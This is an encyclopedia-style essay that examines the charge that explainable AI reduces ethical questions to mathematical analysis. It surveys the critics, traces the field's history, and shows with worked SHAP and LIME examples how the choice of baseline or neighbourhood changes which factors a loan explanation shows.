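# The charge that explainable AI reduces ethics to mathematics

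## What explainable AI is and what it was meant to do

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. These methods can show which entries on a loan application lowered the applicant's score, or which patch of a medical image raised the probability of a disease. The field grew quickly after 2015, as systems built on deep neural networks spread into medicine, lending and hiring. Most published guidelines for ethical AI now include explainability. Critics from media theory, science and technology studies, philosophy and computer science object to the moral importance now attached to the word. They say that the methods, above all those that engineers apply to already trained deep networks, leave social, political and ethical matters out of the calculation, and that people then treat an ethical problem as if computing could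 solve it.

### Why nobody can read a deep network

*Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), written for the French data-protection authority, describes two ways to program a computer to tell photographs of cats from photographs of giraffes. In the older way, the programmer starts from something people already know, that giraffes have longer necks. The program measures how much of the body the neck takes up and outputs "giraffe" if the share exceeds 30%. In the example's made-up numbers, this rule gets 93% of new photographs right. Anyone who asks why a photograph was labelled "giraffe" can be given the full reason, which is that the neck's share of the body was over the threshold.

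A deep neural network starts without any such rule. It is a very large mathematical function made up of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Pixel values go in at one end and a score for each label comes out at the other. At first the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. Training means running labelled examples through the network and, when it gets a label wrong, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students trained a network with 60 million weights on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs under 1,000 labels, without programming in any rules about features such as necks. Its error rate was about ten percentage points lower than the previous best.

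Such a model is usually called a "black box", which is slightly misleading, because an engineer who has the file can inspect every weight and repeat every multiplication. But the engineer cannot match those numbers to ideas. No weight stands for "neck", for example. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and the response to any one of them may depend on a combination of many units. The full record of the calculation therefore contains nothing that a person would accept as a reason.

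Opacity can also have other causes. Paderborn University's *Ethics of explainable AI* lists corporate secrecy, which can hide even a simple model. Simple rules can also become unreadable. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report on public administrations that could not explain the results of their own rule-based software because the code was decades old and programmers had patched it each time the law changed. XAI research mostly addresses the mathematical problem and has little to offer against secrecy or neglected code.

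### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

One alternative to a black box is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly and so needs no separate explanation. Examples include a short decision tree and a formula that adds up a few weighted factors. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* classifies the FICO credit score as interpretable and contrasts it with CreditOptics, a credit model that runs on a neural network. A lender who uses CreditOptics needs a second tool to explain a score.

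That second tool produces a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method generates after training, without changing the model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find it ironic that the remedy for a complicated algorithm should be another algorithm on top. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Martens and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation, which tells a credit applicant that "employment stability" counted in the decision although the model never used it.

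Three families of post-hoc method come up often. The first, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the output. Its two best-known versions are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula serves as the explanation for that case and its near neighbours. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It compares the model's outputs with and without each input, over many combinations of inputs, to divide the gap between a person's score and a baseline, such as the average score, among the inputs.

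Saliency maps do something similar for images. The method calculates how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, then shows the sensitive regions as a heat map over the image.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, a refused loan applicant might be told that they would have got the loan with an income above $3,000. This can be far more useful to them than an attribution. Martens and colleagues imagine an applicant who receives a SHAP list of the hundred most important features, when $200 more income would have been enough to get the loan.

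These methods answer different questions, so two of them can explain the same refusal differently and both be correct. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explainable AI techniques*, count 5,500 papers on the subject in 2024 alone and report no scientific agreement on what makes an explanation valid. Some researchers have moved on to studying the network's internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability, which BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, traces back to earlier methods for identifying what single neurons encode. All three families of methods are limited to describing the model, not the world. They address why the system refused someone credit, not why that person is a poor credit risk, if that is even true. Martens and colleagues observe that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping these two questions apart.

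### From MYCIN to DARPA and Brussels

The wish for explanations is much older than deep learning. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, gave medical advice on infections using rules its builders had collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed its current goal (to determine the category of the organism), the facts it already had, and rule 37, under which an organism with those features, caught outside hospital, very probably belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The doctor could then type HOW next to any of the facts to see where it had come from. For one laboratory result, the program replied "You said so", meaning that the doctor had entered it.

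This worked because MYCIN printed the same rules that had produced the advice, translated into English, so making the explanations faithful took almost no extra work. The trace could show that rule 37 applied, but the experts behind the rule still had to judge whether it was good medicine.

MYCIN's builders openly stated a second motive. They expected experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) likewise treated explanation as a way to encourage acceptance, though their list of what good explanations are for begins with examining the program's reasoning when errors occur. Explanations have since been meant both to help people check a system and to persuade them to accept it, and these aims can conflict.

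DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, popularised the name "explainable AI" with a programme of that title, announced in 2016 and launched in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency wanted systems that could explain their rationale to a user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. It pursued three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, building interpretable models, and inferring an approximate explanation from the behaviour of any black box (the post-hoc approach). Eleven teams worked on techniques and interfaces, and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation. Rather than rely on engineers' judgement, the teams had to run experiments with people, with and without explanations, and measure whether users understood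 the system better, did their task better and trusted the system to the right extent.

DARPA, the largest early sponsor of XAI, considered human beings from the outset, contrary to the common complaint that the field ignored them. Its programme was aimed at end users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst sifting recommendations or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. The people the analyst reports on are not users in this sense.

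European data-protection law drew researchers' attention to that person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people, in certain cases of automated decision-making, to information about the logic involved, and by 2017 researchers were citing it as a reason for their work. *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) traces the change across more than 16,000 publications. It reports that the vocabulary of "explainability" took off in 2016 and gradually displaced the older "interpretability", and that the motives researchers gave widened from engineering to users' trust, legal compliance and social responsibility. It also reports that nearly 60% of the hundred most cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they joined the field, and that only ten of the hundred most cited AI authors appear in the XAI literature.

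Berkouk and colleagues conclude that XAI formed around demands from outside, and the counts support this fairly well. They also hypothesize that XAI as a whole shields the core of AI research from criticism, without any researcher intending it to.

### What explanation was supposed to achieve

By this point explanations had a good deal to deliver. The goals that recur in the literature are not all of the same kind:

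- Debugging is the plainest. A model can give right answers for bad reasons, like the image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag which happened to appear on the horse pictures. An explanation can expose the trick. This is a technical goal.
- Calibrated trust means relying on a system where it is reliable and not elsewhere. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study with people who design AI products, one practitioner speaks of telling the users of a medical imaging system where it is known to fail. The goal is technical in the first place, and acquires an ethical side when a patient bears the cost of misplaced trust. It is also easy to confuse with simply more trust, which is a commercial goal.
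- Detecting discrimination is mixed. That a model's output depends on an applicant's sex is a technical finding. To call the dependence unfair, someone has to judge whether there are good reasons for the difference in treatment, as there are (in Paderborn University's example) for not selling alcohol to minors.
- Accountability, meaning that some person or organisation answers for the outcome, is an ethical and political goal. A method can supply evidence for it and no more.
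- Respect for the person affected is ethical as well. Someone refused a loan should learn why, and should be in a position to contest it.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, call the purposes for which people seek explanations "broadly ethical in nature", though for debugging that is true only indirectly. More importantly, they add that an explanation of a model has to go together with explanations of the decisions people made while developing it. None of the post-hoc methods above explains those decisions.

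Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024) argue in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* that explainability is an instrumental value, so a system is not better simply because it is explainable. In their view, an explanation serves a particular purpose for particular people, and in some settings nobody needs one. They are responding to a normative claim they find behind the call for XAI, "good AI is xAI", and sometimes a stronger one, that only explainable AI is good AI. One of their examples is the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wrote in 2019 that a system is trustworthy only if we can understand why it behaved as it did, and pointed to XAI as the research field that addresses this.

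Alpsancar and colleagues sort the possible purposes of explainable AI into functional ones (keeping a system running and improving it), social or economic ones (satisfying users, for example by explaining a robot's awkward behaviour) and normative ones (giving reasons for a refused loan so that the applicant can contest it). A later summary of the project, the Heinz Nixdorf Institute's *Research in Focus*, adds epistemic purposes and states that existing XAI techniques do not adequately address this variety. They then ask three questions in a deliberate order: when is an explanation ethically obligatory, when does it help a particular person with a particular purpose, and, given those answers, what makes an explanation good? Much technical work skips to the third question by picking a definition of a feature's importance and writing an algorithm to compute it.

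The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the demand for explainable AI is misdirected. He holds that the decision needs explaining, not the process that led to it, and that many applications carry too little risk to need an explanation. In high-risk cases, he argues, the demand is self-defeating, because people turn to machine learning there precisely when they don't know which factors matter. Alpsancar and colleagues agree that not every system has to be explainable, but they reject sorting algorithms or decisions into those that need explanations and those that don't. They attribute explainability to a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, institutions and rules through which it operates, and they think it exists only where people in that setting actually do the explaining.

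This seems right as a description of hospitals and banks, but a regulator must sort cases in advance, and an account that depends on context offers few criteria for doing so. The three Paderborn University researchers concede that any classification of cases is an idealisation and that unforeseen situations will arise.

The instrumental premise is also open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that explanations have intrinsic value as well, because being subject to a system that nobody can explain is dehumanising even when the result is correct. If they are right, respect for the person affected requires an explanation whatever other purposes it serves, and the duty to explain is wider than Alpsancar and colleagues allow. Even then, a SHAP chart might not fulfil that duty.

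On either view, the charge applies to only part of XAI. An engineer who uses a saliency map to catch a faulty classifier makes no ethical claim, and so does not reduce ethics to mathematics. The charge applies when a hospital or a bank offers the same kind of output to a patient, an applicant or a regulator as the answer to a moral demand. In the worst case, the Paderborn group warns, explanations can lead people to accept a technology that is ethically or legally unacceptable.

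## The argument in five premises and who makes it

No single text contains the whole argument against explainable AI. Its parts come from media theory, political geography, philosophy, and science and technology studies, and some of the people who supplied them were writing mainly about something else, such as machine learning in general or the ideal of transparency. Put in order, and illustrated with a refused loan, they come to five premises:

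1. *Post-hoc methods contain value choices but present their results as neutral measurement.* The bank sends the applicant a SHAP chart on which "time at current address" has the longest bar. The length of the bar depends on the baseline, and someone had to decide whether to compare the applicant with all customers or only with those who got loans. The applicant sees the bar but not the decision.
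2. *Much that matters morally lies outside the function these methods analyse.* The function turns an applicant's data into a score. It has no input for why this applicant keeps having to move, or for whether a bank should score people on such a thing at all. This is externalisation, which means placing a morally relevant matter outside what a method represents or outside what its makers answer for.
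3. *The field treats the ethical problem as opacity, which computing can remove.* On this view the applicant's grievance is that nobody could see the reason for the refusal, and a better chart puts that right. Critics call the habit of treating a social or political problem as a technical one "solutionism".
4. *The resulting explanations serve the institutions that decide more than the people they decide about.* The chart helps the bank to close the complaint and gives the applicant little to use against it.
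5. *What institutions owe those people is justification and a say, which no calculation supplies.* Justification means reasons why a decision or procedure is right or legitimate, as distinct from an account of what caused it. The applicant may understand every bar on the chart and still ask why moving house should count against anyone, and who decided that it should.

The conclusion is that XAI reduces ethical and social complexity to mathematical analysis.

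Different evidence bears on each premise. Anyone who can follow the formulas can check whether a method contains value choices. Every credit model leaves things out, so the dispute is over which omissions matter and whether someone else at the bank handles them. A few quotations can't establish what "the field" believes, because that is a claim about thousands of papers. Experiments and court records can show whom explanations serve. The last premise is a moral claim, although the law shows how far some states already accept it.

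A method can leave things out without reducing a subject to what remains. Using a thermometer, for example, reduces medicine to temperature only if someone treats the reading as the diagnosis. To reach its conclusion, the argument therefore needs both the omission and the premise about opacity, that researchers or the institutions using their methods mistake the visible part of the problem for the whole.

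### Insufficient, or harmful

Critics draw a weaker and a stronger conclusion, sometimes in the same article. The weaker one is that XAI is insufficient. It depends only on the premises about omission and justification, and it would hold even if every XAI researcher were modest and every chart helped its recipient a little.

The strong version of the charge is that XAI makes matters worse. Critics who hold it argue that explanations lend undeserved authority to systems and shift the debate from whether a bank should use a model to how well the bank has explained it. This version depends on the premises about the field and about who benefits, and on a comparison that critics often leave unstated. If the alternative is the same credit model without an explanation, critics have to show that the explanation leaves applicants worse off. If the alternative is that the bank gives up the model, they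 have to show that the explanation is what keeps it in use. Both are causal claims that a close reading of XAI papers can't establish.

### Turning an issue into an optimisation problem

The word "reduces" fits Dan McQuillan's work best, though his target is machine learning in general. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*, McQuillan (2021) writes that AI is above all "a mode of abstraction" that lets people treat any issue as a problem of mathematical optimisation. Someone picks an outcome to predict, turns each case into a list of numbers and defines a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The outcome has to be measurable, so it is usually a distant proxy for the policy's goal. The inputs all become quantities that training can trade off against one another, whether they began as Facebook likes or as heart-monitor readings from intensive care.

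McQuillan's clearest example is child protection. An agency can spend money on a deep-learning model that predicts which parents will abuse their children. Child abuse correlates strongly with poverty and drug abuse, so the same money could instead go into reducing poverty and making drug treatment easier to get. A model that ranks parents by risk cannot output that alternative, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of one parent's score would not include it.

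McQuillan says little about XAI itself, apart from the remark that "explainable is not the same as explanatory". The remark is correct, and researchers within the field also make this distinction. Martens and colleagues, for example, separate explaining a model from explaining the world. Applying McQuillan's broader argument to XAI requires the further point that a post-hoc method starts after someone has chosen the outcome and the inputs, so its explanation also omits whatever they left out.

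That step is sound, but it isn't specific to XAI. A short decision tree has the same gap, and so does a points table that a clerk fills in by hand. McQuillan objects to sorting people by numbers at all, and the objection applies to XAI only because XAI serves systems that do this.

Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, examines the narrowing among the people who design the models. *Doubtful Algorithms*, a manuscript that appeared in 2019 as *Doubt and the Algorithm*, reports her interviews with designers of neural networks for border and immigration control. One designer would take an experimental model to the border operations team in the next building and test it against the outputs the team had specified. The designers adjusted weights in a hidden layer and checked whether the risk scores moved towards the target. They had to decide how sensitive the model should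 be and how many false alarms the officers could handle, and a small change in the weights could change the decision about a traveller. The officer sees only a single number between 0 and 1, and none of these choices.

Amoore argues that the procedure puts the decision beyond doubt, even though there was doubt throughout the process of making it. This matters for XAI because feature attribution starts from the final number and leaves out the other settings the designers tried and the numbers those settings would have produced.

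Amoore (2020), in *Cloud Ethics*, comes closest to making the whole charge, arguing that examining code is not enough to understand algorithms and their relations to people, and that nobody can encode ethics into algorithms. One of the book's cases is a New York City bill that would have required the city to publish the source code behind its automated decisions. Amoore thinks this would not be enough, because an algorithm is also made outside the code, through the data and the people who keep modifying it. Amoore (2022), in *Machine learning political orders*, adds that algorithmic systems reduce the many dimensions of politics to a model's output.

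But Amoore's view is hard to use against XAI in particular, because Amoore thinks that people, like algorithms, can give only partial accounts of themselves. Following the philosopher Judith Butler, Amoore treats this as a condition of ethics and denies that opacity began with algorithms. If every account is partial, a SHAP chart can't be at fault merely for being partial, though it would be wrong to present it as complete. An official's justification would also be partial, which complicates the premise that people are owed one.

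Erin McElroy, who reviewed the book for Society and Space, has a more practical reservation. McElroy finds it remote from the people who already organise against such systems, and mentions the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who together stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition. In McElroy's account, the tenants got a say by organising, and an explanation of the system's outputs played no part.

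The premise about hidden value choices has the least support in this literature. McQuillan describes optimisation as value-laden, and Amoore shows that designers make choices, but both discuss choices in the model. Whether LIME and SHAP add further value choices is a separate question that can only be answered by examining their formulas.

### Transparency without politics

Eugenia Stamboliev, of the University of Vienna, makes the most direct attack on XAI as a field in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (2023). Stamboliev accuses the field of depoliticising transparency, which means presenting a question of power or conflicting interests as a neutral matter for experts. The paper starts from the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring system and falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Many scholars responded by calling for more explainable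 AI. Stamboliev thinks this response implies that the algorithm was merely broken and that experts could have repaired it, as if it were separate from the policy it served.

Stamboliev sees two kinds of hiddenness in such a case. People cannot follow a deep network's calculations, and the people in charge decide what not to explain or share. Stamboliev would worry more about those decisions than about the calculations, but XAI research focuses mostly on the calculations. That focus may even distract from the decisions, a danger Stamboliev raises by quoting the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's question, "what does visibility conceal?"

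Stamboliev's other complaint is about the audience. Stamboliev takes the end users in Gunning and Aha's account of XAI to be professionals, and argues that the people the decisions affect should count as well.

Stamboliev's evidence supports the charge as a tendency in the field, but not as a rule. Stamboliev cites a handful of papers. One reports that machine-learning researchers unofficially define transparency as the opposite of "blackbox-ness", and another discusses trust in medical AI without mentioning anything beyond engineering. But leaving politics out of an engineering paper does not prove that its authors think politics is irrelevant. Stamboliev also concedes that not all XAI debates are apolitical and names exceptions, including researchers who want explanations for a wider range of people. Alpsancar and colleagues would be another exception.

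For most of the article, Stamboliev defends the weak version of the conclusion. Stamboliev calls XAI a good start, says that explanations would have been essential for the Dutch officials, and wants to keep XAI as one part of a wider public education about AI. The concluding section defends the strong version, that XAI depoliticises transparency in a way that strengthens its own power and voice and limits those of the people affected. Stamboliev gives much less support for this version. Stamboliev suspects that XAI would have changed little for the accused parents, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

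Some of the missing support comes from an article about transparency in general, *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018). It examines an argument found in both freedom-of-information laws and calls to publish algorithms, that observing a system gives people insight into it, and that this insight gives them the knowledge to govern it and hold it accountable. The article describes ten limitations of this ideal. Disclosure can achieve nothing when the people it exposes have no reason to fear exposure, and the trade in personal data has so far continued despite a good deal of it. An organisation can disclose so much that nobody finds the important record. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information and work out what it means, as if they were well-informed consumers with plenty of alternatives.

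Only some of this applies to XAI. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that anyone can govern a system by looking inside it, but LIME doesn't look inside. Their points about power and the burden on individuals apply much more directly. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what to change and leaves them to change it. If the bank has no duty to reconsider, even a perfectly clear explanation gives the applicant no power over the bank.

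David Berry, a theorist of digital culture, focuses on the person who receives the explanation. He argues that systems which complete people's searches and draft their emails also weaken their ability to connect facts into an explanation of their own. If so, explanations are reaching readers who are less and less able to use them. Berry also warns that legal duties push companies towards explanations that give them legal cover and may persuade more than they inform. These are worries about incentives rather than findings, but they bear on the premise about whom explanations serve. Berry still sees value in the demand for explanation. He thinks it could help the public contest automated decisions, and that scholars in the humanities could contribute by asking what it takes for a person to understand one.

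### Whether there is anything to explain

A different objection is that XAI may be attempting the impossible. A person sees a handwritten zero as a sort of upright oval, while a network trained on thousands of scanned zeros finds complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels that no programmer could have specified in advance. Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, calls these two ways of abstracting incommensurable, a term from the philosophy of science for things with no common measure. Fazi argues that communicating an abstraction requires some shared experience, and people and networks have none. DARPA's programme and others like it treat explanation as translation from the machine's terms into human ones, but researchers who open the black box may find nothing to translate, because no human representation was ever possible.

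This objection concerns knowledge and has no direct bearing on justice. If Fazi is right, computing cannot remove the opacity, and XAI fails at its own task whether or not that task was the right one. Fazi leaves this question for further work and allows, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that people may be able to interpret what they cannot translate.

A counterfactual about the applicant's income shows how the output responds to an input that people already understand, without translating the network's internal patterns. Fazi's objection therefore applies more strongly to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers look for recognisable ideas inside the network, than to the post-hoc methods that critics of XAI usually have in mind.

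Pressing this objection is also risky, for a reason Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020) give in *Enchanted Determinism*. They looked at how experts and journalists talk about deep learning and found the language of magic alongside claims of superhuman accuracy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called its success "a kind of magic". A reporter described a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as one that no human would ever make. Campolo and Crawford use "enchanted determinism" for this way of describing a system as impossible to explain yet able to reveal what people are really like.

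Their main example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who tried to detect sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Software cropped the faces, a neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simpler statistical model used the scores to classify the person. Wang and Kosinski reported 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. They had difficulty explaining the result, and wrote that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret.

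Campolo and Crawford point to the choices that this talk of superhuman perception covered up. The researchers used only white faces and allowed for only two genders and two orientations. The human judges were online workers paid small sums, so beating them shows little about what people in general can do, and even less about whether anyone should judge sexuality from a face. The researchers could have explained and defended each of these choices without understanding any of the network's weights.

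The general danger is that if a system is beyond human understanding, its designers can ask "how could we have known?" when it does harm. A critic who insists that deep networks are alien to human thought gives them the same excuse, even unintentionally. This makes the strong version of the charge harder to prove. Leaving a system unexplained isn't a neutral baseline that XAI can only worsen, because the designers may already be benefiting from the lack of an explanation.

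Campolo and Crawford also have reservations about XAI. They ask "interpretability for whom?" and note that post-hoc explanations may come only after the harm. They think a system is interpretable only to someone who knows the social setting in which it operates, which is close to the position of Alpsancar and colleagues. Campolo and Crawford still regard research on fairness, accountability and transparency as the most productive response so far. Crawford also co-wrote the article on transparency, and the two articles are consistent, because people remain responsible for a system they cannot see inside, even though seeing inside it would not by itself make them answerable.

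### Three complaints that differ from this one

Suppose someone invented a perfect explanation method, one that was always faithful to the model, did not reduce its accuracy and made sense to everyone. The refused applicant would then know exactly how the model had arrived at the score, but would still have no justification and no say. The charge that XAI reduces ethics to mathematics would stand, while other common complaints about XAI, which people often confuse with it, would disappear or change.

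One objection to explainable AI is that its explanations are unfaithful, a technical failure that a better method would fix. Unfaithfulness can make a bad situation worse, since a false reason is useless to someone who wants to contest a decision. But a critic who relies entirely on this objection will have to withdraw it as the methods improve.

Another complaint is that explainability reduces accuracy. Campolo and Crawford quote researchers who describe inherent trade-offs between accuracy, transparency and interpretability, and Fazi cites the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that the goal was accurate information, not interpretability. People who make this complaint think explanation is too much to require of a model, whereas the critics of XAI think explanations are of too little use to the people affected. Someone can hold both views, but each needs its own evidence, and whether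 a trade-off exists has to be checked case by case.

The last is that validation is enough without explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how, and on this view a well-tested model deserves the same treatment. Its supporters agree with the critics that XAI gets too much attention, but they would replace it with more measurement. If measurement leaves out the ethical question, this proposal is more open to the charge than XAI is. A trial can show that a credit model predicts defaults well among people who move house often, but it doesn't test whether it is acceptable for the bank to count frequent moves against an applicant who moved because the rent went up.

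## What post-hoc methods calculate and the value choices they contain

The formulas behind SHAP and LIME are short enough to check by hand for value choices beyond those already in the model.

### How SHAP divides a score

The game-theory rule behind SHAP is called the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the inputs of a model:

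$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the share of input $i$, shown as the length of its bar on the chart. $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is its size. The sum runs over all such groups. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's own values and the others have stand-in values, so the square bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights that change by the proportion of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. (An exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.) The share of an input is therefore the average change it makes over all orderings.

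Most models can't run with an input missing, so they need stand-in values. These come from a baseline, which the formula doesn't specify.

Lundberg and Lee make a strong case for the rule. They prove that only the Shapley value has three "desirable properties": the shares add up to the whole gap between the baseline output and the actual output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof assumes that someone has already chosen $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list a series of published methods that define $v$ differently and get very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is slightly too harsh, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing a given gap, though it doesn't determine which gap to divide.

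### A postcode that disappears

Suppose a bank scores the risk that an applicant will default as

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab$$

where $a$ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and $b$ is 1 if they live in a certain postcode; otherwise each is 0. Because of the last term, a missed payment adds 0.4 to the score of someone who lives elsewhere and 0.6 to the score of someone in the postcode. An applicant with $a = b = 1$ scores 0.9. The bank refuses anyone above 0.6.

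We can compare this applicant with a person who lives elsewhere and has never missed a payment ($a = b = 0$), whose score is 0.1. The two inputs can be added in two orders. If the missed payment is added first, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a change of 0.4. If it is added after the postcode, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, a change of 0.6. The missed payment's share is the average of these changes, 0.5. For the postcode, the changes are 0.2 and 0.4, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to the 0.8 gap between the applicant's score and the other person's.

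Suppose the baseline is instead a neighbour who has never missed a payment ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) and scores 0.3. The applicant has the same postcode, so the postcode receives 0 and the missed payment receives the whole gap of 0.6. The new baseline removes the postcode from the explanation, even though the model and the applicant's data haven't changed. The model adds 0.2 of that 0.6 only for missed payments in this postcode, but on the chart it now looks like a consequence of the applicant's conduct alone.

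| Baseline | Baseline score | Missed payment | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives elsewhere, no missed payment | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lives in the postcode, no missed payment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lives elsewhere, missed payment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

In practice the baseline is often a group. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that, for a widely used version of the method, an attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against its members. If nobody in the group has missed a payment, the postcode's share is 0.27 when 10% of the group live there and 0.03 when 90% do. A lender that drew its comparison group from the local branch's customers would make the postcode look unimportant, perhaps without intending to.

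All these numbers are correct, but they explain different things, such as why the applicant scores worse than a neighbour or worse than people across the city. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this with research on everyday explanation, which found that people always explain why one thing happened rather than another. Comparing the applicant with a neighbour treats their shared postcode as background that needs no explanation. An applicant who suspects the bank of penalising a district would want the postcode's effect explained, so whom to compare the applicant with is a value choice as well as a technical one.

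*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues that tabular data (rows of facts about people, as in a loan file) rarely has a neutral baseline, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. A common choice is to set every input to zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that this can give odd results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In the bank's data, zero means "lives elsewhere" only because a programmer coded it that way.

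According to *RelShap* (2026), however, the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as the candidates have the same distribution as the training data, and matters mainly when someone has skewed or manipulated them. This finding applies to two random samples of the same customers, but not to the choice between all customers and the successful ones, because those groups differ by design. Small samples cause a separate problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different background samples can explain the same person's result differently. A larger sample reduces this noise, but it doesn't determine which population to draw from.

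The effect also appears in real lending data. Merrick and Taly trained a five-input model on records from the loan company Lending Club and examined its rejection of a high-income borrower with a default score of 0.28. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00 when the borrower was compared with all applicants, and the number of recently opened accounts received most of the weight (0.10). The same three inputs received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the comparison was with accepted applicants only. These numbers are small, but the gap to be explained was only 0.23. A borrower who saw only the first comparison would think that income and debts had played no part.

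Someone also has to decide which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important input to the same statistical model can change, and an input's contribution can even switch sign, depending on whether the explanation is of a probability, its log-odds (another scale for probabilities) or the final yes or no. The postcode model's explanation also changes if it covers the refusal the applicant received instead of the score. With the person from elsewhere with no missed payment as the baseline, neither the postcode nor the missed payment alone would have led to a refusal, so each receives half of the explanation. The postcode's share rises from three-eighths to half, this time without a change of baseline.

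### Neighbourhoods and distances

LIME has no single baseline case, but it depends on a neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case $x$ as

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

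In the first line, $f$ is the model, $G$ is a family of formulas simple enough to read, and $g$ is one of them. "Arg min" means that the explanation, $\xi(x)$, is the $g$ with the smallest total. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complicated formulas, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model near the case $x$. LIME calculates $\mathcal{L}$ by squaring the difference between the model's output and the simple formula's output for each altered copy $z$ of the case, multiplying it by a weight $\pi_x(z)$, and adding up the results. The simple formula works on $z'$, a simplified version of the copy, such as a list of which words a text contains. The weight (where exp is the exponential function) shrinks as a copy gets further from $x$. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood, which controls how fast the weights shrink.

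We can apply LIME to the refused applicant, using the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ as the copies, straight-line distance, and a simple formula with a constant and one weight for each input. In a very wide neighbourhood the missed payment gets a weight of 0.5 and the postcode 0.3, as in the first SHAP calculation. As the neighbourhood narrows, the weights approach 0.6 and 0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of inputs in an explanation. With a cap of one, LIME keeps the missed payment and drops the postcode.

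Lundberg and Lee say that LIME's settings are chosen by rules of thumb. Making the neighbourhood as small as possible doesn't solve this, because the simple formula can degenerate as its width approaches zero (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, *s-LIME*, 2022). Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that any choice of simplified inputs and formulas has drawbacks, and proposed giving users an estimate of how faithful each explanation is.

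The width $\sigma$ seems to be a value choice only in a weak sense, since nobody has a stake in it and it is hard to say which setting favours the applicant. The cap is a value choice in a stronger sense, because it determines which reasons the applicant never hears about.

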